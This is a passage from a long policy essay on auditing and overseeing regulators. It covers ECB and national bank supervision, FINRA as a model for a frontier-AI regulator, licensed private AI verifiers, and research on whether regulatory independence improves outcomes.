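The best reply to the claim of an audit gap is that many national auditors never had the access they were supposed to have lost. The Working Group on Public Audit Deficits tested this in 2012, before the ECB took over supervision, using results from thirteen national auditors and the European Court of Auditors. Seven of the fourteen had no mandate over their main financial supervisor. Five had a mandate and full access to the files they asked for, Poland's auditor had partial access, and the Dutch auditor had a mandate but no access to files on individual banks.

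Ten of these countries were in the euro area by 2015, and only two of them, France and Germany, had auditors with both a mandate and access to bank files. The Task Force listed eight national auditors, including Lithuania's and the Netherlands', as no longer able to examine the supervision of large banks. But Lithuania's auditor had said in 2012 that it had no mandate, partly because the ECB had advised limiting its audits to the central bank's real estate, equipment and capital. The Dutch auditor got an explicit right to confidential data only in 2014, the year the ECB took over.

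Auditors' own accounts of their mandates also differ from what the statutes suggest. The laws of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Portugal seemed to permit performance audits of supervision, but the countries' auditors told the Working Group they had no mandate for them. German law seemed to limit the auditor to financial management, but BaFin opened its bank files to the auditor, who found them complete. The ECB refused to open its files, although the law on auditing it covered operational efficiency, so practice mattered as much as the wording of the law.

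This reply rebuts the claim that the EU took away a well-established check. Germany and a few other countries lost a real check, but much of the euro area did not. The gap could still be harmful. If nobody outside the supervisor examined how Italy supervised its banks in 2012, that is a reason to worry about Italian supervision at the time, and it doesn't justify leaving the ECB unexamined.

The Working Group's results also fit the idea that supervisors inherited their exemptions from central banks. Wherever a national auditor had full access, the supervisor was separate from the central bank. In six of the seven countries whose auditor had no mandate, the supervisor was the central bank or had administrative or operational ties to it. But a central bank can evidently function while auditors examine its supervision of banks, as the Federal Reserve does. The European Court of Auditors found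 in 2016 that Canada's state auditor has equally full rights over bank supervisors.

### Whether access led to interference

The Dutch auditor observed supervisory decisions more closely than almost any other auditor. For the joint audit, it attended the annual meeting at which the Dutch supervisor made its decisions on small and medium-sized banks. If auditors make supervisors timid, an auditor who attends the meeting should do so more than one who reviews the decisions two years later.

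The auditors' findings were mostly useful for comparing countries. The Dutch supervisor routinely told each small bank to hold extra capital. Until 2015 the German supervisor usually told a bank to fix its business first, and demanded more capital only if it didn't. A low-risk small bank in Germany might go twelve years between special audits, while every small Dutch bank had a full review each year. The Dutch supervisory budget per bank was eight times the Austrian, Finnish or German one, though the Task Force warned that the figures were not really comparable.

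The auditors did not tell either supervisor to copy the other. Germany moved towards the Dutch approach in 2016, but it did so to follow guidelines from the European Banking Authority. There is no sign that the Dutch auditor's presence changed a decision about any bank, but this is only weak reassurance, because the auditors wrote the report and were poorly placed to notice whether people behaved differently in front of them.

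The best-known American case is the one-time audit of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending that Congress ordered in 2010. Congress's auditor, the GAO, published it in July 2011. Congress had asked about matters such as collateral, contractors and conflicts of interest, not whether the Federal Reserve should have lent the money. The GAO found that the regional reserve banks had awarded eight of their ten largest contracts without competition, mainly because of urgency. It made seven recommendations, which the Federal Reserve agreed to consider seriously.

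After the audit, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had campaigned for it, announced that it had uncovered $16 trillion in secret loans. That total counted an overnight loan again every time the borrower renewed it. Once the GAO adjusted for the length of the loans, the figure was about $1.1 trillion. The audit didn't interfere with the Federal Reserve, but it gave politicians a number they could use to attack the Fed. It is also a limited test of whether audits interfere, since the emergency programmes were largely over and the auditors could not have influenced them.

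Politicians can also choose what the auditor examines. In April 2015 Bulgaria's parliament assigned the state auditor to examine the central bank's supervision of banks, which the auditor's ordinary mandate did not cover. A parliament may have good reason to do this after a banking scandal. But if a majority can order an audit whenever it dislikes a supervisor's decision, the supervisor has to consider the majority's wishes before it decides. An auditor that chooses its own subjects poses less of this risk.

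Brazil comes closest to a counter-example. In November 2025 the central bank put Banco Master, a mid-sized lender, into liquidation. The following month Jhonatan de Jesus, a member of the federal audit court and a former congressman, gave the central bank 72 hours to justify the decision and asked whether it had considered less drastic options. In January 2026 he ordered an inspection and did not rule out stopping the sale of Banco Master's assets. The central bank objected that the full court should decide, not one member. De Jesus suspended the inspection, and the central bank then agreed to one after talks between the heads of the two institutions.

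This was much closer to an instruction than anything the European auditors had attempted. Demanding reasons within three days during a liquidation, with a possible freeze on asset sales, puts pressure on officials while they are still carrying out their decision. It could also help the owners of a failed bank, who gain from delay. Supervisors elsewhere can fairly cite it as proof that an audit is not always a harmless review of files.

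But the Brazilian court has powers that the European Court of Auditors lacks. It can issue binding orders, including temporary ones, and one member can act before the rest have voted. Congress also chooses two thirds of its members. A country with a similar audit court has good reason to bar the court from halting a supervisor's decisions, and perhaps to make it wait until a liquidation is complete before examining the case. Neither restriction requires permanently denying auditors access to the files.

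### When an exemption does more harm than good

The earlier bank examples allow a rough comparison of the harms. Keeping a bank open when it has a 60% chance of collapse costs the public €2 billion more on average than closing it. Closing a bank with only a 30% chance of collapse costs €1 billion more on average than waiting. Leaving aside leaks and the cost of the audit, an exemption therefore does more harm than good if auditors would prevent more than one wrongful delay for every two needless closures they provoke.

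Nobody has measured that ratio, but the 2023 audit offers a way to start. The auditors closely examined ten of the 110 banks that the ECB supervised. Researchers with access to the files could compare later changes in capital requirements at those ten with changes at banks of similar risk outside the sample. If requirements rose only at the ten, the ECB was probably reacting to criticism of particular decisions, which is what defenders of exemptions fear. If requirements moved closer to the ECB's own ranges at risky banks both inside and outside the sample, and did not rise at sound banks, the auditors would have improved the ECB's method.

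A second test is whether supervisors' files changed after 2019. We would expect examiners who fear auditors to write shorter memos, hedge more and grade more loans as doubtful without a matching rise in defaults. If none of that happened, and auditors kept finding faults that the ECB's internal auditors, the courts and Parliament had missed, it would be hard to justify keeping auditors out of supervisors' files elsewhere.

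## The case for an industry-funded regulator under public supervision

The *Slaughter* ruling, which lets the president dismiss the heads of most federal agencies, has strengthened the case for a regulator whose board the president doesn't appoint. One option is a self-regulatory organisation, a private, usually industry-funded body that writes and enforces an industry's rules under a government agency's supervision. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

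### How FINRA works

Suppose a brokerage talks its retired clients into needless trades to earn commissions. To deal with the public, it had to join FINRA. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy notes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983. FINRA now has more than 3,200 member firms, which fund it through fees.

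FINRA writes the rules that brokerages must follow. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a firm in the industry, while an industry governor must have a current or recent association with one. The SEC has to approve a new rule before it takes effect, and an approved rule binds every member with the force of law. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them, though it rarely does.

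FINRA then conducts thousands of examinations a year to check whether firms obey. If its examiners find the needless trades, FINRA can fine the brokerage or expel it. The brokerage can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. So the SEC has a say over both the rule and the penalty, while FINRA does most of the examining and enforcement.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation does a similar job for the electricity grid, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The commission can order it to propose a standard on a particular issue but, as Thomas points out, can't impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC, by contrast, can write the missing rule itself. The grid body also has a committee of industry engineers who can warn its board directly about new risks. This would be useful in AI, where a developer's own staff will often notice a danger first.

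### Pay, speed and a protected board

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. Congress does not let civil servants earn that much, but a private regulator funded by industry could offer it. Without such salaries, an AI regulator would struggle to keep experienced staff, as bank supervisory agencies do when they underpay.

An industry-funded regulator need not be private, however, since levies on firms already fund many public regulators in Europe. Thomas accepts that Congress could give a public agency the same freedom over pay, funding and procedure as it gives self-regulatory organisations, but argues that in practice it doesn't. This argument is about American politics, and it has less force in countries where legislators are more generous to their public regulators.

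A private body could also write rules faster, because company engineers would help to draft them and the usual federal timetable for rulemaking wouldn't apply. But Thomas recognises that members have little reason to hurry, since left alone they would do best to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. He would therefore let the supervising agency request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. For that threat to work, the agency must be able to write a competent rule, so it too needs some of the expensive engineers.

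*Slaughter* made the protected board a more valuable advantage of an industry-funded regulator. Thomas would give board members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. But the president could still dismiss the head of the supervising agency, which would approve the body's rules and budget and hear appeals from its decisions. If the body refused to clear a dangerous model and the developer appealed, a president who wanted the model released could get it released by threatening to dismiss the agency head, without removing any board members.

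The board would still make a difference, because the agency would have to overrule an existing finding, which is harder than preventing anyone from recording it. But the protection is weakest against leniency, and we should expect politicians to favour leniency towards troubled firms if the forbearance argument is right.

### Three designs for AI

In June 2026 Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", citing FINRA and the grid body as precedents. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made a similar proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which puts more weight on testing models before release. Thomas, who had first suggested copying FINRA in April, published the most detailed design at the end of July. It would build the supervising agency around the Center for AI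 Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models.

| | Google | Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising agency | Possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Unspecified federal oversight | A new regulator built from part of CAISI |
| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Two or three more independent members than industry members |
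| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | A levy on companies that provide computing power |
| Before release | Developers attest that they followed their own published safety framework | Developers share models up to 30 days ahead, voluntarily at first | Models must pass safety tests, even if only the developer will use them |
| Main check | Annual outside audits | The body's own tests, with help from outside auditors | Audits by the body's enforcement staff |

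Under Google's proposal, auditors would check only whether a developer had followed its own framework until the body has standards of its own, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. They would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, which summarise a model's abilities and tests. Google wants this for consistency and to protect trade secrets. But an AI auditor who can't ask for other documents would be in much the same position as the European Court of Auditors before the ECB opened its files.

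Hassabis also wants the body to develop secret tests that developers can't train their models to pass, and to coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger warrants one. Once the process had proved effective, models would have to pass the body's tests before release in the American market. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, sees the practical reasons for starting with volunteers but wants a clear and precise plan for making the system mandatory.

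The proposals also differ on who decides which companies count as frontier developers. Google and Thomas would both start by counting any company that has trained a model using at least 10^26 computing operations, and later switch to a test of what models can do. Google would let either a federal standards institute or the new body write that test, and Hassabis would have the new body write it. Thomas gives the job to the supervising agency because the threshold determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, and existing members could set it to suit themselves. Thomas has the better argument, because a body that chooses its own members can exclude a rival from the vote or burden a start-up with costs it can't afford.

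### What happened to the Treasury plan

Within days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The story, which Claims Journal carried, left unclear who would fund the regulator and what the SEC would do. Thomas acknowledges that the SEC has unmatched experience with self-regulatory organisations, but objects that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

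The idea had wide support at first. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive among its backers, and Elon Musk called Hassabis's framework a good starting point for discussion. The White House circulated a draft executive order internally, but The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that the order had stalled by August.

President Trump did not agree to create the body. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, attributes this to lobbying by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who separately raised concerns with him about who would sit on the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Bessent himself warned Congress in September against letting the large laboratories capture regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's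 *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

Instead, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September under which the companies would arrange their own audits, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. Hassabis had told Axios that he ideally wanted the new body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026), but it still didn't exist in early December.

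Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang had commercial reasons to prefer light regulation, but their objection was fair. A company has good reason to ask which of its rivals would write the rules.

### Capture when there are only a few members

FINRA's critics accuse it of favouring the firms that fund it. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, who said that fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them periodically than to comply. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought that at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases, so it isn't neutral, but borderline cases are unlikely to explain the difference between 13 and none.

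An AI regulator would probably be easier to capture than FINRA. If 3,200 brokerages paid equal fees, losing one would cost FINRA about 0.03% of its income. If five AI developers shared the cost equally, each would supply 20%, and a threat to withhold payment would be serious. Thomas's levy on computing power, with upper and lower limits set by Congress, would spread the cost over many more customers. Making fees compulsory would also weaken the threat. But a levy would not reduce the influence developers gain from their expertise, because five companies employ many of the people who understand these systems.

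A public majority on the board may not be enough either. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe a worry about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses its public focus. Under their proposal, money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe", AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would test the models. They would also tie companies' funding to guaranteed access to their models over several years, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw them after an unwelcome result.

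This division addresses the most important conflict of interest, because whoever defines "safe" can make every later test easy to pass. Its weakness is that someone outside the industry has to keep paying for the standards, and the usual funder is a legislature, which can withdraw the money.

### Which public duties reach a private body

FINRA owes the public less explanation than a government agency does. It isn't subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal agencies' records, or to the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally makes agencies publish draft rules, consider comments and justify their decisions in court. But when FINRA disciplines a firm, securities law requires it to bring specific charges, hear the firm's defence and give written reasons for any penalty.

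The SEC is an agency, so the duties of a public body apply whenever it has to act on FINRA's work. It publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment, and a court can review its reasons for upholding a penalty. But if FINRA's examiners notice the needless trades and do nothing, there is no proposed rule or penalty to review. The SEC can discover the lapse by inspecting FINRA, but the retired clients may never learn that an examiner saw the trades. The 13 brokerages without a label are a similar case. A decision not to act gets the least outside scrutiny, as with Britain's limits on auditing the Bank of England.

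State audits are limited in the same way. Since 2010 American law has required the Government Accountability Office to report every three years on how well the SEC oversees FINRA. These reports evaluate the SEC, so they are no substitute for reading FINRA's own files. Private funding can also prevent the state auditor from auditing a regulator, as in Latvia.

Google's white paper provides for audits of developers, with confidential reports to the new body, but not for an audit of the body itself. An outsider could not find out whether the staff had read or acted on a report. Thomas would have the supervising agency examine the body and punish it for failing to enforce its rules. Hoefer would add regular reporting and make any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

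A private regulator need not have any of these gaps. Congress could apply freedom-of-information rules to an AI body by name and give its auditor the right to read the body's files. Each duty would reduce the speed that makes the model attractive, but an audit after the event would reduce it very little.

### *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*

The US Constitution also limits what Congress can delegate to a private body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, such a body may help an agency regulate, but the agency must keep control. Thomas concludes that the supervising agency would have to approve all of an AI body's rules, and that giving the body sole power to enforce them would raise constitutional problems. Some courts have indicated that the agency must be able to edit the rules as well as approve them.

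Alpine Securities, a brokerage, tested how far the doctrine applies to penalties. FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. Because membership is compulsory, an expelled brokerage might have no business left by the time it won its appeal. In 2024 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, objected to this arrangement. FINRA changed its rules and could no longer expel a firm before the SEC had considered the case. In April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, which left self-regulation in place, the Washington Examiner reports.

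This makes it hard to decide when a ban on releasing an AI model should take effect. If it takes effect only after the agency's review, the developer may release the model in the meantime. If it takes effect at once, the developer may lose months of sales before the agency rules, and will argue that it is in Alpine's position. That argument is weaker than Alpine's because a company that can't release one model can still sell its others, though a start-up with only one model would have a stronger case.

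Hoefer would let the private body test, investigate and recommend, while a federal agency makes the final decision on whether a company may release a model. The European Commission has a similar role in the EU's plans for failing banks. But the Commission's officials usually have only a day to judge a technical finding, and officials with so little time will mostly rely on the people who produced it. The arrangement makes a public official responsible for a decision that the official may not understand.

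### Moves to take powers back from FINRA

Some members of Congress want to abolish FINRA. Representative Lisa McClain introduced the Restoring Accountability in Market Supervision Act in April 2025 to transfer FINRA's rulemaking, examination and enforcement powers to the SEC. A House subcommittee discussed the idea in March 2026, but the bill has seen little action, according to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*. McClain complains that investors with a grievance have to use an industry-run system of private justice. Sceptics doubt the SEC could take over FINRA's examinations, because the SEC had lost hundreds of employees the year before.

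The chief executive of one technology firm told The Daily Upside that brokers and advisers would rather answer to the SEC because it has fewer rules. This evidence is second-hand, but it counts somewhat against the charge of capture, since firms that had fully captured their regulator would have little reason to want another one.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of market activity that investigators use to detect insider trading and manipulation. The SEC ordered the industry to build it after the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. It is run by an organisation that FINRA oversees, and exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for it, as CNA reports. Under the proposal, exchanges and brokers would send their data to the SEC or its designee, and the SEC would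 cover its own costs with money from Congress.

The SEC blames cost overruns and a decentralised system of governance. Similar problems could arise if AI companies share the cost of testing equipment, as Nguyen and colleagues want. These problems are weaker evidence of how well FINRA regulates brokers, because they came largely from several organisations trying to run one system together. The proposal was still open for comment in December.

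### Private verifiers that developers choose

Under another proposal, the government would license several private organisations, which supporters call independent verification organisations, to check AI developers, and each developer would hire one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets" in which licensed private regulators compete. The nonprofit Fathom turned a version by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes and developers volunteer for verification in return for a trusted signal and more legal clarity.

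Legislators' support for the idea has been mixed. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill that offered developers protection from some lawsuits failed.

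An earlier draft of the federal bill would have had verifiers judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, as well as whether the developer followed them. Judging adequacy is much more useful than checking what Google's first audits would cover. But the draft gave nobody the power to make a company follow a verifier's advice, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

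An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But they usually choose and pay the auditor, which is the main objection to these schemes. Nguyen and colleagues compare them to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. An agency that gave a poor rating risked losing the customer to a competitor, and this arrangement undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

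Competition between verifiers can produce bad results even if they are all honest and none lowers its standards. Suppose there are five, and each has an 80% chance of rejecting a particular unsafe model. A developer with only one attempt gets the model through 20% of the time. If the developer can go to the next verifier after each rejection, and the verifiers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the model is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it passes about 67% of the time. If the verifiers tend to miss the same danger, extra attempts help the developer less, but having five verifiers also provides less protection.

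Supporters reply that the government can revoke a lax verifier's licence. This works only if someone detects the laxity before an accident happens, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval. It also recommends standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Because the developer would still be the customer, it calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The simplest change would be for the licensing agency to collect the fee and assign the verifier, which would remove most of the verifier's incentive to please the developer and prevent the developer from trying one verifier after another.

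Readers of an independent audit would still need to know how much it had established, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which the paper recommends that the leading developers reach soon, relies less on their word and gives auditors more confidential information. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Findings would also lapse when the facts behind them changed, because an update can make an accurate report misleading within days. A licence that treated every audit as a simple pass would not show the level of assurance or whether the findings still held.

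The Institute for Law & AI would replace the verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a developer's risks, so it has a reason to be strict that a verifier paid a fee lacks. But an insurer with $10 billion of capital loses at most $10 billion, even if an accident costs fifty times more, so it has no financial reason to care about losses above that amount. Insurance would suit harms that are common enough to price and small enough for insurers to cover, which excludes most of the catastrophes that a frontier AI regulator would exist to prevent.

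## Does independence lead to better regulation?

If ministers push supervisors into sparing weak banks, banks under more independent supervisors should have fewer bad loans. Economists and political scientists have tested this and several similar predictions, and most found that independence helps. Their results are weaker than they look, partly because nobody has a good measure of either independence or good regulation. Official inquiries into four of the best-known regulatory failures since 2010 also put most of the blame on causes other than ministers' instructions.

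### Bad loans after a reform

Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020), in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, studied more than 3,000 banks in about 40 countries from 1999 to 2019. They recorded who appoints and removes the head of each country's bank supervisor, how long the head serves, and whether the supervisor needs the government's approval for its rules and budget. In the year after a country made its supervisor more independent, the share of a bank's loans that had gone bad was 2.8 percentage points lower than the bank's size, the state of the economy and similar factors would predict.

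The effect is so large that a bank with 8% bad loans would be down to about 5% within a year, perhaps because its supervisor no longer needed a ministry to approve its budget. The timing of the reforms suggests a simpler explanation, which is that bad loans are high after a crisis and tend to fall anyway. Many of the reforms came in 2003 and 2011, and the researchers think the second cluster was probably a reaction to the financial crisis. Governments also clean up banks in other ways at the same time as they reform supervision. Ireland, for example, reorganised its supervisor in 2010, the year in which a new state agency began buying the banks' bad property loans. Those loans would have left the banks' books however the supervisor behaved. The study allows for good and bad years that all countries share, but this doesn't help if the countries that reformed had the worst crises.

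The study's result on lending makes this explanation more plausible. The paper describes a 0.18% fall in lending after a reform, but by its own definition of loan growth, the estimate means that a bank's loans were about 16% lower than they would otherwise have been. A drop that large in a year looks more like the aftermath of a crisis, or the result of a government taking over banks' loans, than the effect of a tougher supervisor, though one might also make banks lend less and more carefully.

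The researchers have since published a version that compares levels of independence, using an index for 98 countries and data on about 2,500 banks in 69 of them. Sowerbutts (2025), in *Regulatory independence and financial stability*, reports that each extra unit on the index goes with a share of bad loans 0.4 percentage points lower. She doesn't say how many units the index has, so it is hard to tell whether this is a large difference, but it is easier to believe than 2.8 points from a single reform. The link held for banks large and small, with and without political connections, and was stronger where the central bank was the supervisor.

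The researchers couldn't test whether independence prevents systemic banking crises, because there were too few crises to study. During crises, the link between independence and bad loans was less reliable than in normal times. The findings therefore leave out much of the case for independence, because sparing weak banks costs the most when many of them fail together.

The result also depends on the choice of index. In slides from June 2025, Fraccaroli and colleagues report that the link disappears when they replace their index with other researchers' measures of supervisory independence. They can reasonably discount at least one of these measures, because the index by James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine counts things such as whether people can sue the supervisor, which has little to do with politicians. But results for central bank independence also conflict. Fraccaroli and colleagues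 found no significant link between central bank independence and bad loans, while *The Impact of Central Bank Independence and Transparency on Banks' non-performing Loans* (2024) reports one in a sample of 39 countries.

Barth, Caprio and Levine also ran the survey of bank regulators that supplies much of the data for this research. Their 2004 comparison of 107 countries found that rules forcing banks to disclose accurate information worked better than giving supervisors more power. Power is different from independence, but it may change the effects of independence. In their summary on the World Bank's blog, Fraccaroli and colleagues report that independence can backfire where supervisors are very powerful, and suggest capture as a possible reason. Their index measures only independence from politicians, so a supervisor that did whatever the banks wanted could still get the highest score.

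Sowerbutts cites research showing that policies on mortgages and consumer credit are looser before elections, which is separate evidence that the political pressure is real. We would expect this if the forbearance argument is right, but it doesn't show how much of the pressure a change in the law removes.

### Legal clauses and actual behaviour

All of these indices measure legal independence, which Fraccaroli and colleagues themselves note can be misleading. Turkey's bank regulator had strong legal independence, but the IMF found several channels through which the government might influence it. Germany's BaFin had weak legal independence, but in 2016 the IMF found no evidence that the finance ministry was influencing its supervisory decisions.

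Hanretty and Koop tested the link between legal and actual independence using the careers of 321 heads of 87 agencies. The simple correlation was almost zero, at 0.03. A relationship appeared only after they adjusted for the rule of law and the number of political actors who could block a measure, and it was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in legal independence, a typical difference between agencies, raised actual independence by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. A similar increase in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had about twice the effect. The result for legal independence became less certain when they allowed new governments nine or twelve months, instead of six, to replace an agency's head.

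Researchers disagree about which clauses to count when measuring legal independence. Hanretty and Koop left out the question of who appoints the regulator's head because the answers didn't fit with other signs of legal independence. Fraccaroli and colleagues included it in their index. Both choices are defensible, but a law changing who appoints the head could raise a country in one ranking and not in the other.

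### Stars for competition agencies

Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty later tried to measure the quality of a regulator's work instead of its results. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) covers competition agencies, which police mergers and cartels, in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. It measures quality using the ratings of one to five stars that a trade publication, the *Global Competition Review*, gives these agencies each year. The publication bases its ratings on its staff's judgement and a survey of people who deal with the agencies, mostly lawyers and economists.

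Koop and Hanretty scored each agency's legal independence on 18 items. An agency that was average in every respect had a 20% chance of getting at least four stars. Raising its independence from average to the top fifth increased the chance to just over 40%, a bigger improvement than adding 100 staff would bring. But Germany's cartel office, among the least legally independent, got five stars, and Mexico's new commission, which had the highest independence score, got three.

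The weakness of this study is that the stars partly reward independence itself. The publication gives credit for pursuing domestic cartels, former state-owned companies and government-sponsored distortions of competition. An agency that dropped such a case to please a minister would lose stars, however good its economics. Lawyers who make a living from competition cases may also think more highly of an agency that brings many.

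Formal accountability didn't improve the ratings. Moving an agency to the top fifth for accountability cut its chance of four stars from 20% to about 12%, although the effect wasn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Koop and Hanretty suggest that reporting duties may create red tape, or may let political influence back in because agencies anticipate what politicians will say. This gives some support to regulators who fear being questioned after a decision. The result has little bearing on state audit, however, because the eleven duties in the index were mostly routine, such as sending parliament an annual plan, and none involved an auditor reading the agency's files.

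### Examiners who take turns at the same bank

In any comparison between countries, differences that nobody measured could explain the result. An American rule avoids this problem. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually at intervals of 12 or 18 months. The bank doesn't choose whose turn it is, so any consistent difference between state and federal ratings should come from the examiners.

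In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared federal and state examiners using confidential bank ratings, which run from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the main sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then reversed some of these downgrades by upgrading banks more often.

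The leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient than federal examiners had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay the money they received from the government in the financial crisis. Banks with a particularly large gap between their state and federal ratings were also more likely to get into severe trouble later.

In response to an earlier draft, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) pointed out that state and federal examiners share information and often agree on a rating together, whoever is formally in charge. It also objected that a harsher rating isn't necessarily the right one, since state examiners may know more about local conditions. The first objection strengthens the result, because coordination should make the ratings more similar, so the true difference may be larger. The ratings alone can't rule out the second,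 but if state examiners had simply been better informed, we wouldn't expect more bank failures in the states with the most lenient examiners.

This study also exposes a problem with using bad loans to measure the quality of supervision. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans, along with more capital and lower profits. A strict examiner makes a bank admit that a loan has gone bad, so reported bad loans rise before actual bad loans fall. Banks can report excellent figures for years if their examiner is lenient. The cross-country research treats a fall in bad loans as a success, but the supervisor helps decide what counts as a bad loan. A much better test would be an outcome that the supervisor can't define, such as the cost of the banks that eventually fail.

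### Capture and local loyalty

Agarwal and colleagues also looked for the reasons behind the leniency. State examiners were softer where they had less money and fewer skilled staff, and above all where local unemployment was high. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job. Their 2012 draft had attributed some of the differences between states to capture by the industry, but they had changed their minds by the following year.

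So an examiner may spare a bank for much the same reason as the minister who worries about four thousand jobs, even if no minister has intervened. Banning ministers from instructing examiners can't do much about a concern that the examiners share. Moving the decision to someone further from the local economy might help, and the federal examiners were further from it. The study is therefore better evidence for that kind of distance than for legal independence, which it didn't measure.

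Other research has also found little sign of examiners trading leniency for jobs. In work cited by Fraccaroli and colleagues, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that movement between regulators and banks fits better with people joining regulators to learn skills that banks will pay for. That motive would give examiners a reason to be thorough. But the finding doesn't rule out capture in which examiners come to see the world as the firms do because the firms supply most of their information.

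Having two supervisors may protect against capture, since capturing both should be harder for a bank than capturing one. Fraccaroli, in *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans*, found fewer bad loans under shared supervision in countries where the risk of capture was high, although the overall link weakened once he allowed for changes over time. In the United States, however, Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision was more lenient when two supervisors alternated than under the older system, in which the federal examiner came every time. A second supervisor probably helps only if the more lenient one can't undo what the stricter one has done.

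### Fukushima

Official inquiries interview the people involved and read their documents, so they can show how a particular regulator came to ignore a particular danger, which statistics like these can't. But they can't show how often regulators fail, because nobody holds an inquiry into a regulator that quietly resisted its minister and prevented a disaster.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out the power needed to cool its reactors, and three of them melted down. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power.

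An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear disaster "manmade" in its July 2012 report. It found that the nuclear regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all power. NISA didn't order TEPCO to act. In the early 1990s, another safety body had considered whether plants should prepare for a long power cut, and had asked the operators to write the justification for not preparing.

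The commission concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. The operators knew far more than NISA's officials, many of whom rotated through the ministry and moved on before they could catch up. Politicians were responsible in a broader sense, because successive governments had promoted nuclear power through the same ministry that oversaw its safety. But that policy lasted decades, whereas the forbearance argument is about politicians being short-sighted before an election, and the commission's account doesn't depend on a minister having told NISA to ignore the risk of tsunamis.

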